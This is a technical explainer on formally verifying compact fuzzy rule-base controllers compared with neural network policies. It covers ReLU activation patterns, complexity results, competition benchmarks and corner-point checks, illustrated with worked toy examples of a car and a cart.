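# Formal verification of compact fuzzy rule bases compared with neural network policies

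## Policies, fuzzy rules and formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a system meets a stated requirement, or to find a case in which it fails. Engineers have used it on computer hardware and software for decades. Controllers produced by machine learning are harder to verify, and how much harder depends on their form. A neural network may contain millions of adjustable numbers that mean nothing individually, whereas a fuzzy rule base may consist of a few dozen if-then statements that a person can read. Some researchers therefore build controllers out of fuzzy rules, or train fuzzy rules to imitate a neural network, hoping that a program can then check the result for every possible input.

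### Policies and neural networks

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. For example, an agent might control a car that follows another car moving at a steady speed on a straight road. The agent observes the gap between the cars, from 0 to 100 metres, and the closing speed, from 0 to 20 metres per second. The policy maps these two numbers to a braking level between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking).

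A neural network computes such a function in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear step to the result z. In a ReLU network (short for rectified linear unit) that step is max(0, z), so positive sums pass through unchanged and negative sums become zero. A toy network for the car needs only two such units. Write x₁ for the gap divided by 100 and x₂ for the closing speed divided by 20:

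- a₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- a₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- braking = 0.64 + 0.36a₁ − 0.24a₂

At a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 16 m/s, x₁ is 0.3 and x₂ is 0.8. The first unit outputs 0.5, the second outputs 0, and the braking level is 0.82. Real networks do the same arithmetic with far more units, and a training procedure sets the weights.

### Fuzzy rule bases

A fuzzy rule base is a set of if-then rules whose conditions hold to a degree between 0 and 1. Here is one for the same car:

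- If the gap is short and the closing speed is high, then brake at 0.9.
- If the gap is long and the closing speed is low, then brake at 0.1.

A membership function is the curve that gives the degree to which an input counts as, say, "short". In this example, "short" falls linearly from 1 at a gap of 0 m to 0 at 100 m, and "high" rises linearly from 0 at a speed of 0 m/s to 1 at 20 m/s. "Long" and "low" are their mirror images. At 30 m and 16 m/s, the gap is short to degree 0.7 and long to degree 0.3, and the speed is high to degree 0.8 and low to degree 0.2. These degrees measure how well each word fits a known value, and are not probabilities.

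The firing strength of a rule is the degree to which all its conditions hold together. With multiplication standing for "and", the two rules fire like this:

| Rule | Degree for the gap | Degree for the speed | Firing strength | Consequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short and high | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| long and low | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

A rule's consequent is its output value. The rule base returns the average of the consequents, weighted by firing strength, which here is (0.56 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1) / (0.56 + 0.06) ≈ 0.82.

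The braking level depends on the operator used for "and" as well as on the wording of the rules. TU Delft's course text *SC4081 Knowledge Based Control Systems* lists both the minimum and the product as common choices. With the minimum, the firing strengths become 0.7 and 0.2, and the braking level drops to 0.72. Anyone who wants to prove something about a rule base therefore has to know which operator the controller uses.

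The example also has no defined output at a gap of 0 m and a closing speed of 0 m/s, because neither rule fires and the average becomes zero divided by zero. Designers usually avoid this by writing a rule for every combination of terms. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) does so with triangular membership functions whose degrees always add up to 1. The firing strengths then also add up to 1, so no division is needed, and one fixed formula gives the output within each box of inputs between neighbouring triangle peaks.

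Fuzzy rules come in two main families, which differ in what follows the "then". A Mamdani rule has a fuzzy output, such as "then braking is hard", where "hard" is itself a membership function over braking levels. The name comes from Mamdani and Assilian (1999). Their paper *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, first published in 1975, turned a human operator's rules of thumb into an automatic controller for a model steam engine. Evaluating Mamdani rules takes more steps than evaluating the other family. The controller cuts off each rule's output curve at the height of its firing strength, takes the maximum of the cut-off curves at every output value, and reduces the combined curve to one number, often its centre of gravity. In an example from TU Delft, three rules set the heating power of a burner from a flow rate. For a flow that is approximately right, the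 combined curve has heights 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1 at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 watts, and its centre of gravity is at 72.12 watts.

A Takagi-Sugeno rule has an ordinary number or formula as its output. Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, combined fuzzy conditions with a linear relation between inputs and output. Such a rule might end "then brake at 0.2 plus 0.03 times the closing speed". If all the slopes are zero, the output is a constant, as in the two car rules above. Specialists call this the zero-order or singleton case.

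Takagi-Sugeno rule bases are easier to work with in verification because their weighted average is already a formula in the inputs. The centre of gravity used in Mamdani rule bases is more awkward because the usual computation divides the output scale into discrete points and, as TU Delft notes, makes the result nonlinear in a way that depends on the shapes of the output curves. Mamdani rule bases have still been formally checked. In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) did so for rule bases that control units in StarCraft 2.

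### Verification as a search for a violation

A safety property is a statement that none of a given set of undesirable situations ever happens. For the car, one such property could be that the braking level is at least 0.8 whenever the gap is at most 30 m and the closing speed is at least 16 m/s. Infinitely many inputs meet those conditions, so nobody can test them all.

The standard way around this is to negate the property and search for an input that satisfies the negation. Here, that means an input with a gap of at most 30 m and a closing speed of at least 16 m/s that produces a braking level below 0.8. Finding such a counterexample disproves the property. If none exists, the constraints are unsatisfiable, which proves that the property holds for every input. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates this with the function f(x) = x and the claim that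 the output is at least 1 whenever x lies within 0.1 of 1. The claim is false because x = 0.99 satisfies its negation.

The car's rule base is small enough to verify by hand. Let w₁ and w₂ be the firing strengths of the "short and high" and "long and low" rules. The output is below 0.8 exactly when 0.9w₁ + 0.1w₂ < 0.8(w₁ + w₂), which simplifies to w₁ < 7w₂. Within the stated range, "short" holds to at least 0.7 and "high" to at least 0.8, so w₁ is at least 0.56. Similarly, w₂ is at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so 7w₂ is at most 0.42. Since w₁ is always greater than 7w₂, the negated property has no solution, and the rule base is safe in this one respect.

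Weakening the speed condition from 16 to 14 m/s gives a stronger property, which is false. At 30 m and 14 m/s, the firing strengths are 0.49 and 0.09, and the braking level is only about 0.78. This input gives the designer a concrete counterexample to examine.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver automates the search. It handles logical formulas whose symbols have a meaning fixed by some theory, such as the arithmetic of real numbers. According to *Controller Synthesis with Inductive Proofs for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2015), the solver either gives values for the variables that satisfy all the constraints or reports that none exist. In practice it may also give up or run out of time without determining whether such values exist. Ernest and his co-authors used Z3, a popular SMT solver.

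The choice of theory matters because a proof covers only the arithmetic in its formula, which may differ from the arithmetic in the running controller. Lecture notes from Wellesley College use Z3 to search for a number x with x + 1 < x. No integer satisfies this, but if x is a signed 4-bit number, as it might be on a very small computer, x = 7 is a solution because adding 1 makes the value wrap round to −8.

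A tester instead picks inputs, runs the policy and looks at the outputs. In the false version of the car property, the violating inputs fill about 1.4% of the range, all between 25 and 30 m and between 14 and 15 m/s. A hundred tests at random points in the range would miss them nearly one time in four. More tests make a miss less likely, but the tester does not know beforehand how large the violating region is, or whether there is one. Ernest and his co-authors write that numerical evaluation can find counterexamples but cannot establish that there are none. A proof, however, covers only the property somebody wrote down, and a dangerous controller can satisfy a badly chosen property.

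A model checker is a related tool for systems that change over time. It takes a property and a transition system, which is a set of starting states and a rule for which states can follow which. It checks whether every run of the system satisfies the property and, if not, returns a run that violates it. JKind, the model checker used in the StarCraft work, can handle systems with infinitely many states, which matters for variables like distance and speed.

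How far a verifier can be trusted depends on whether it is sound and whether it is complete. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) allows three results: the property holds, it is violated, or the result is unknown. A verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever it returns "holds". It is *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is correct.

Many fast methods are sound but not complete, because they replace exact outputs with rough bounds. For the true car property with 16 m/s, a crude method could bound the numerator and denominator of the weighted average separately. The numerator is at least 0.504 and the denominator is at most 1.06, so the braking level must be at least 0.48. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, which holds because the real minimum is about 0.82.

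Papers define "sound" and "complete" differently. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound only if its counterexamples are also genuine. A tool that raises false alarms is therefore unsound by that definition but only incomplete by the survey's. For safety, wrongly reporting that a property holds is worse than a false alarm, because it lets a dangerous controller through. This can happen with sophisticated solvers, which *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns may contain heuristics that break soundness. Completeness takes computing time, and for ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-complete.

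### One decision, a whole run, or two policies

People who say that they have verified a controller may have answered any of three different questions.

The simplest kind of property concerns a single decision and requires the output to meet some condition for every input in a given range. The braking property and the four properties that Ernest and his co-authors checked are of this kind. The formula includes only the policy, not what happens to the car, or to the soldiers in the game, after the decision.

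The closed loop is the controller together with a model of its environment, and a closed-loop property concerns a whole run, such as whether the car ever hits the one in front when it starts from any of these states. Verifying single decisions is not enough to establish such a property. Suppose full braking reduces the closing speed by 8 m/s every second. The rule base never brakes harder than 0.9, so it needs about 28 m to bring a closing speed of 20 m/s down to zero. If the run starts at that speed with a gap of 20 m, the cars collide, although every decision along the way satisfies the braking property.

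An SMT solver can search for a run that reaches an unsafe state if it is given a copy of the controller and the equations of motion for each time step, with the copies linked together. Checking fifty steps requires fifty copies, and a proof that no such run exists covers only those fifty steps. Model checkers often avoid this limit by induction, showing that no step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. Ernest and his co-authors left the dynamics of StarCraft out of their proofs. They expected that including them would be very valuable but much more difficult.

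Verification can also check whether two policies agree, which matters when the rule base is a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate another policy. Here the original policy is a neural network, and training the surrogate on its decisions is called distillation. Researchers usually report fidelity, a measure of how closely the two policies agree on a sample of states, but they measure it differently from study to study. A verifier can go further and check whether the two outputs differ by more than, say, 0.05 on any input.

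The toy network and the two car rules show why a sample may mislead. At a gap of 30 m, both brake at 0.82 when the closing speed is 16 m/s, and they agree to within 0.01 at 14 m/s. But at a gap of 100 m and a closing speed of zero, the network brakes at 0.4 and the rule base at 0.1. A sample of close encounters would never include that state. An exact search would find it, but its formula must include the neural network that the rule base was meant to replace, as well as the rules.

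## Why a neural policy is hard to verify

A neural network with ReLU units divides its input space into pieces, and within each piece the output is a linear function of the inputs. Computers solve linear problems quickly, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units, which makes verification hard.

### On/off patterns

A ReLU unit, max(0, z), is on when its weighted sum z is positive and off when z is negative. Fixing each unit as on or off eliminates every "max" from the formula, leaving only sums and multiplications by constants. The search for a violation then becomes a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities that fast algorithms can solve.

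The toy car network has two units and therefore four patterns. The first unit is on when x₂, the scaled closing speed, is larger than x₁, the scaled gap, and the second is on when x₁ is larger. Suppose the braking level must be at least 0.55 whenever the gap is at most 60 m and the closing speed is at least 8 m/s. Then x₁ lies between 0 and 0.6, x₂ lies between 0.4 and 1, and each pattern gives one linear problem:

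| First unit | Second unit | Where the pattern occurs | Braking level | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₂ ≥ x₁ | 0.64 + 0.36(x₂ − x₁) | 0.64 |
| off | on | x₂ ≤ x₁ | 0.64 − 0.24(x₁ − x₂) | 0.592 |
| on | on | x₂ = x₁ | 0.64 + 0.6(x₂ − x₁) | 0.64 |
| off | off | x₂ = x₁ | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No pattern allows a braking level below 0.55, so the property holds. If the designer had required at least 0.6, the second row would provide a counterexample, because the network brakes at only 0.592 at 60 m and 8 m/s.

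A network with n undecided units has up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about a million for 20 units. A small control policy with two layers of 64 units has up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ patterns if all 128 units are undecided.

That figure is an upper limit, and the real number is often far lower. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output), each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs. Since n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, twenty units produce at most 211 pieces instead of a million. Extra inputs raise the highest power of n in this formula. Extra layers increase the number of pieces even more, because each new layer can cut every existing piece again.

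### How verifiers avoid most patterns

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic procedure. The verifier first leaves out the on/off behaviour of the ReLUs and gives only the linear constraints to a linear programming solver. If this looser problem has no solution, the property holds. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies every ReLU, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier picks one unit, splits the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off, and repeats the procedure on each. The property holds once every branch of the resulting tree ends without a solution. The tree can be exponentially large, so verifiers split as rarely as possible.

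Verifiers avoid splits mainly through bound propagation. Starting from the allowed input ranges, the verifier works out the lowest and highest possible z for every unit, layer by layer. The property from the previous section covers gaps of at most 30 m and closing speeds of at least 16 m/s. In that range x₂ − x₁ is at least 0.5, so the first unit is always on and the second always off. Only one pattern remains, so the proof needs no split. The braking level in that pattern is 0.64 + 0.36(x₂ − x₁), which is at least 0.82.

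A verifier can also propagate bounds backwards from the output. Isac and colleagues give an example with three ReLU units in which a violation would require an output of −1 or less. The output is one unit's value plus twice another's, and neither value can be negative, so the verifier reaches a contradiction without splitting.

Simple ranges treat the units as independent, which can make their combined bounds too loose. Suppose the car also has a warning light whose brightness is the sum of the two units' outputs, and the designer wants to prove that it never exceeds 1.1 for the inputs in the table. Over that range, x₂ − x₁ lies between −0.2 and 1, so the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second at most 0.2. Adding these gives a bound of 1.2, which is too high to prove the 1.1 limit.

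Branch-and-bound, which combines splitting and bounding, fixes this with one split, so it checks two cases instead of four. If the first unit is on, the second outputs zero and the brightness is at most 1. If the first unit is off, the brightness is at most 0.2.

Better bounds would have made even that split unnecessary. For z = x₂ − x₁ between −0.2 and 1, the first unit's output is at most (5z + 1)/6 and the second's is at most (1 − z)/6. The brightness is therefore at most their sum, (2z + 1)/3, which is at most 1. Because both bounds depend on the same z, adding them takes into account that the units cannot both be large.

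Linear bounds of this kind are the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the tool tightens its bounds by gradient ascent, runs on graphics processors, and includes the constraint from every split when it calculates the bounds. NeuralSAT, which came second, uses a technique from logic solvers called conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of on/off choices is impossible, it records the conflict and skips later branches that contain it. PyRAT, which came third, can split the input ranges instead of the units on smaller problems, which suits controllers because they often have only a handful of inputs.

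### Worst-case complexity

These techniques help on many networks, but no known method is fast on all of them. Computer scientists describe this difficulty using the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

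Searching for a violation is a case of reachability, the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network maps any input that satisfies one set of linear constraints to an output that satisfies another.

In their 2017 paper on the Reluplex solver, Katz and colleagues claimed that ReLU reachability is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate, but they did not show that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of which ReLU units are on or off, which takes one bit per unit. A linear program can then check whether any input with that pattern violates the property. Reachability therefore takes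 only polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

The other half of the proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or not B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y or w" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − w). The sum of the clause values is the number of satisfied clauses. Network inputs can also be fractions, so the construction has to exclude everything except 0 and 1. The original method did not exclude all other values, so Sälzer and Lange replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero exactly when x is 0 or 1. A fast method for finding violations in every network would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

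Simplifying the network does not necessarily make verification easier. In the extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output. The same is true if the weights and biases can take only one negative value, one positive value and zero. The one-layer result depends on letting the number of inputs grow. For a fixed number of inputs, one layer of units divides the input space into only polynomially many pieces, which a verifier could check one by one.

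Verifying a network with only a few inputs can still be hard if the network has enough layers. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) report in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verifying a single pass through a network with four inputs and at most four units per layer is NP-complete when the input and output regions are convex, as boxes are. They also report that verification takes polynomial time for networks of width 1 and is NP-complete for width 3, while width 2 is an open problem.

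These results concern the search for a violation. Deciding whether every allowed input is safe is coNP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no comparably short certificate is known for showing that none exists, so a proof of safety may have to record the whole search tree. Isac and colleagues cut such proofs by 37 to 82% on average by deleting facts that the verifier had derived but never needed.

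Many controllers use smooth functions such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent instead of ReLU. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that an exact verification algorithm for these networks exists if and only if there is one for the arithmetic of real numbers extended with the exponential function. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether that arithmetic has such an algorithm, and the question is still open. If the verifier may be wrong by a small tolerance, reachability for these networks is NP-complete too.

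Verifying quantised networks, which compute with whole numbers of a few bits each, against specifications over bit-vectors is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP.

### In a loop with the environment

A fifty-step check of the two-unit car network uses one copy of the network for each time step, so it involves a hundred ReLUs and up to 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns. A policy with 128 units reaches 896 ReLUs after seven steps. The check also has to handle the equations of motion, which often contain sines, cosines and products of variables.

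Bournez and colleagues show how far the difficulty can rise. They feed the output of a width-4 network back in as its next input, so that the same small network computes every step. They then ask whether any starting state in a given region leads to a target region. The answer depends on how the problem limits the number of steps:

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Written in unary (fifty marks for fifty steps) | NP-complete |
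| Written in binary (a few digits for millions of steps) | NEXP-complete |
| None | undecidable |

NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. An undecidable problem is one that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

The proof builds a network that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape of zeros and ones. A single number encodes the tape in base-4 digits, with 1 standing for a zero and 3 for a one, so the tape "one, zero" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Numbers whose first digit is 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. Because there is a gap between these ranges, a continuous function can distinguish them, and multiplying by 4 brings the next digit to the front. Most points in a box of starting states do not encode any tape, so the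 network's fourth coordinate permanently flags a run as soon as the network reads an invalid digit. Deciding whether the network ever reaches the target is then equivalent to deciding whether the machine ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

These networks are very different from a trained controller because they need exact arithmetic with unlimited digits, which no running controller has. Multiplying by 4 also moves nearby states further apart, whereas a controller that steadies a vehicle tends to bring them together. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the two harder rows of the table would not apply to systems in which nearby states never move apart. They also say that their worst-case analysis does not explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

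Practical closed-loop verifiers usually work step by step instead of using one huge formula. They compute a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then repeat the process from that set. Each set is a little too large, and the errors can compound. For example, a system might rotate a square of possible states by 45 degrees at every step without changing its size. A verifier that can store only upright boxes has to draw a new box around the tilted square, and each new box is √2 times as wide as the last. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the true set and may overlap an unsafe region that the system never enters.

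Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verified neural policies in closed loop by this kind of method. Their policies choose at random between two or three actions, with probabilities that the network computes from the state. The verifier groups states into polyhedra and uses mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some whole-number variables, to bound each action's probability within a group. If the range of probabilities is too wide, it splits the group. It then follows the groups from step to step and returns an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. These were the lowest bounds, on a four-core computer:

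| Task | Hidden layers | Steps | Upper bound on probability of failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small starting region | 2 × 32 units | 20 | 0 | 1 min |
| Bouncing ball, large starting region | 2 × 32 units | 20 | 0 | 33 min |
| Adaptive cruise control | 2 × 64 units | 7 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 × 64 units | 6 | 0.057 | 69 min |

The step counts were typically the largest the method could handle within three hours. A coarser setting for cruise control finished in 29 minutes but gave a bound of 0.62. Both bounds are correct for the same task, so the higher one mostly reflects the looseness of the method and is a poor measure of how dangerous the policy is.

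### What current verifiers can handle

The oldest benchmark in the field uses neural networks that issue the advice of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that each network receives five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the relative speed, and chooses among five recommendations: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties, one of which requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex was built to check properties like this on networks of about 13,000 parameters.

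ACAS Xu was still one of the 25 benchmarks at VNN-COMP in 2025, but it was among the smaller ones. The networks that Kaulen and colleagues list range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and its properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Each benchmark's proposer set the time limit for each question, and the limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours, so a hundred questions could have an average of 3.6 minutes each. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time carried no penalty, which strongly discouraged guessing.

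The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its number of parameters than on how many units remain undecided after bound propagation, which varies with the property as well as the network. If only one pixel may change, most units in a huge classifier may never switch. A safety property for a controller often covers a wide range of speeds and distances, over which many units can switch even in a small network. Architecture also matters. The competition's vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters, but their proposers had to make them unusually shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them.

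VNN-COMP tests single decisions. A sister competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural controllers in closed loop. In the 2026 edition, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools worked on twelve benchmarks. One of the tools, CORA, settled 21 of its 23 tasks. It proved 14 properties, found violations of 7, and left 2 undecided. Eighteen of the answers took less than ten seconds each. A selection shows the scale:

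| Task for CORA | Controller's hidden layers | Length of run | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 5 × 20 units | 5 s | proved | 3 s |
| Bringing a quadrotor to a set height | 3 × 64 units | 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Steering round an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 × 64 units | 6 s | proved | 412 s |
| Steering round an obstacle, robust training | 2 × 64 units | 6 s | proved | 2 s |
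| Docking a spacecraft | 2 × 256 units | 40 s | undecided | 95 s |

The two steering controllers are the same size, but one took about 180 times as long to verify as the other. Training had made the faster one less sensitive to small changes in the state. In the docking task, simulated runs looked stable while the computed set of possible states grew uncontrollably, much like the boxes around the rotating square.

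The same competition includes a closed-loop benchmark related to ACAS Xu. Nine networks, each with five layers of 20 units, advise an aircraft once a second on whether to climb or descend. A second aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the two must stay out of a danger zone for ten steps. If the pilot always responds with the middle of the allowed accelerations, CORA proves safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and finds violations at 25.5 and 28.5. With the worst allowed accelerations, only the descent at 19.5 feet per second is safe.

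The proofs in this competition cover short runs and mostly narrow sets of starting states. In the car task, the following car's initial speed can vary by only 0.2 m/s. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. The spread of states matters as much in these runs as for single decisions, because a wider set leaves more units undecided at every step.

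Neural verification is intractable in the worst case, and better software will not change that unless P = NP. In practice, what engineers can verify depends on the network, the property and the length of the run, and they can verify far more today than when Reluplex appeared. Many small control networks can be verified, some of them in seconds. A small rule base therefore has little advantage when the network is just as small and the property is narrow. It has more to offer when the starting region is wide, the run is long or the network is large, provided that the rule base is the controller in use.

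## Why a small rule base is easier to verify

A fuzzy rule base also divides its input space into pieces, but its membership functions fix the borders, so a designer can list every piece before verification starts. If the rule base follows a few common conventions, the lowest and highest outputs within each piece occur at its corners. The designer can then check many safety properties by running the controller on a short list of corner points and comparing the outputs with a limit.

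The conventions are:

- Each consequent is a constant.
- The membership functions of each input are triangles, and each triangle falls to zero exactly where its neighbours peak.
- The firing strength of a rule is the product of its degrees.
- There is a rule for every combination of terms.

In *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, Arnett, Cook and colleagues worked under the same restrictions when they prepared a pendulum controller for Z3. They call it a Mamdani controller, but it uses only the centre point of each output curve, so every consequent is a constant. This method can therefore still work for some controllers described as Mamdani.

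### One formula per cell

Suppose an input u lies between two neighbouring peaks at a and b. The triangle that peaks at a holds to degree (b − u)/(b − a), the one that peaks at b holds to degree (u − a)/(b − a), and all the others are at zero. The two degrees add up to 1. Chen, Wang and colleagues (1999) point out in *Theoretical analysis of a fuzzy-logic controller with unequally spaced triangular membership functions* that the peaks can be unevenly spaced. A designer can therefore place them closer together where the controller has to react to small changes.

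With two inputs, two terms apply to each, so at most four rules fire. If the degrees are p and 1 − p for one input and q and 1 − q for the other, the firing strengths add up to

pq + p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1.

Each additional input doubles the number of rules that can fire, but their firing strengths still add up to 1. The output is therefore the sum of each consequent times its rule's firing strength.

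Take a cart that should stay at a target on a straight track. The input e is how far the cart is to the right of the target, and v is how fast it is moving to the right. Both range from −1 to 1. Each has three terms, N (negative), Z (zero) and P (positive), which peak at −1, 0 and 1. The output is a push, where positive numbers push to the right. Nine rules cover every combination:

| | v is N | v is Z | v is P |
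|---|---|---|---|
| **e is N** | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **e is Z** | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| **e is P** | 0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

The peaks divide the input square into four cells. In the cell where e and v both lie between 0 and 1, Z holds to degrees 1 − e and 1 − v, and P holds to degrees e and v. The output is

(1 − e)(1 − v) × 0 + (1 − e)v × (−0.6) + e(1 − v) × (−0.8) + ev × (−1.0) = −0.8e − 0.6v + 0.4ev.

The other three cells have the same formula except for the number in front of ev. It is −0.2 where only v is negative, 0.2 where only e is negative, and −0.4 where both are. On the border between two cells either e or v is zero, so the ev term vanishes and the formulas agree. In other rule bases the remaining numbers can also change from cell to cell, but Arnett and colleagues show that the formula for a controller with two inputs is always a constant plus multiples of e, v and ev.

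### Why the extremes lie at corners

The formula contains ev but no e² or v², so the output is a straight-line function of either variable when the other is fixed.

In a box that lies within one cell, the output is a straight line in e when v is fixed, so moving e from any point to at least one end of the box does not lower the output. With e fixed at that end, the same is true of v. These two moves lead to a corner where the output is at least as high as it was at the start, so no point in the box has a higher output than the highest corner. The same argument works for the lowest output, and for any number of inputs.

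Aydin Gol and Belta (2012), in *Time-Constrained Temporal Logic Control of Multi-Affine Systems*, use a stronger version of this result, which they credit to Belta and Habets. A function is *multi-affine* if it is linear in each input separately, and its value anywhere in a box is a weighted average of its values at the corners. For the box with e from 0.5 to 1 and v from 0 to 1, the corner outputs are −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −1.0. At the point (0.6, 0.25), their weights are 0.6, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.05, so the output is −0.57, the same as the cell formula gives. In effect, the box is a rule base with the corner outputs as its consequents.

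If the box is a whole cell, its corners are at the peaks of the triangles, where one rule fires fully and the others do not fire, so the output at each corner is that rule's consequent. For example, at e = 1 and v = 0, only the rule for "e is P and v is Z" fires, and the output is −0.8. A reader can therefore see from the table that the output lies between −1.0 and 0 in this cell and between −1.0 and 1.0 across the whole controller.

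These bounds are exact because the controller actually produces the output at each corner. Checking the corners therefore always decides whether the property holds. It holds if every corner satisfies the limit, and any corner that breaks the limit is a counterexample. The loose bounds that network verifiers start from can leave a true property undecided.

### A proof and a counterexample

Suppose the designer wants to prove that the output is at most −0.2 whenever e is at least 0.5 and v is at least 0. This means that a cart well to the right of the target and not moving back must get a push to the left. These inputs form the box from the previous example, which lies in a single cell. The highest corner output is −0.4, so the property holds for every input in the box.

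Now suppose somebody enters the wrong consequent for "e is P and v is Z", so that it is +0.2 instead of −0.8. The same four points give:

| e | v | Original output | Output with the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The property fails. The clearest counterexample is the input (1, 0), where the cart stands still at the far right of the track and the controller pushes it further right with a force of 0.2.

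The corner values also determine how far the consequent, c, can safely move. The output is c/2 at (0.5, 0) and c at (1, 0), while the outputs at the other two corners do not depend on c. Both c/2 and c are at most −0.2 exactly when c is at most −0.4.

Random testing would also have caught this fault quickly, because the property fails for every v below 1/3, a third of the box. But the corner check takes four evaluations no matter how small the violating region is.

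If a box extends over several cells, the designer first cuts it along the cell borders. Suppose the property has to hold for v from −0.5 instead of 0. The border at v = 0 divides the new box into two parts, whose corners are the six points with e at 0.5 or 1 and v at −0.5, 0 or 1. The output at (0.5, −0.5) is −0.05, so the wider property is false even with the original rules. Whether that matters depends on the application, since the cart is already returning to its target.

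Arnett and colleagues replace any input outside the normal range with the nearest boundary value, so a reading of e = 1.7 counts as 1. A bound on the output over the whole range therefore also holds for readings outside it.

### How much work a check takes

An input with k membership functions has k − 1 gaps between its peaks. A rule base with d inputs therefore has (k₁ − 1) × (k₂ − 1) × … × (k_d − 1) cells, each with 2ᵈ corners. Going through every cell takes this many evaluations:

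| Inputs | Membership functions per input | Rules | Cells | Corners, counted cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 | 49 | 36 | 144 |
| 4 | 5 | 625 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 3 | 729 | 64 | 4,096 |

The second row gives the size of the pendulum controller. A computer can do any of these checks almost instantly. The last column counts many corners several times because neighbouring cells share them. The cart controller has only nine different corners, one for each rule. A property that concerns a small box takes even less work, since only the cells that overlap the box need to be checked.

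The numbers of cells and rules grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is only practical for small rule bases. The number of cells grows slowly, however, when the designer refines an existing input. In the third row, adding a sixth membership function to one input raises the number of cells from 256 to 320. A neural network's pieces are harder to list because their borders run at an angle and their positions depend on all the weights, so a verifier has to locate the pieces before it can find their corners.

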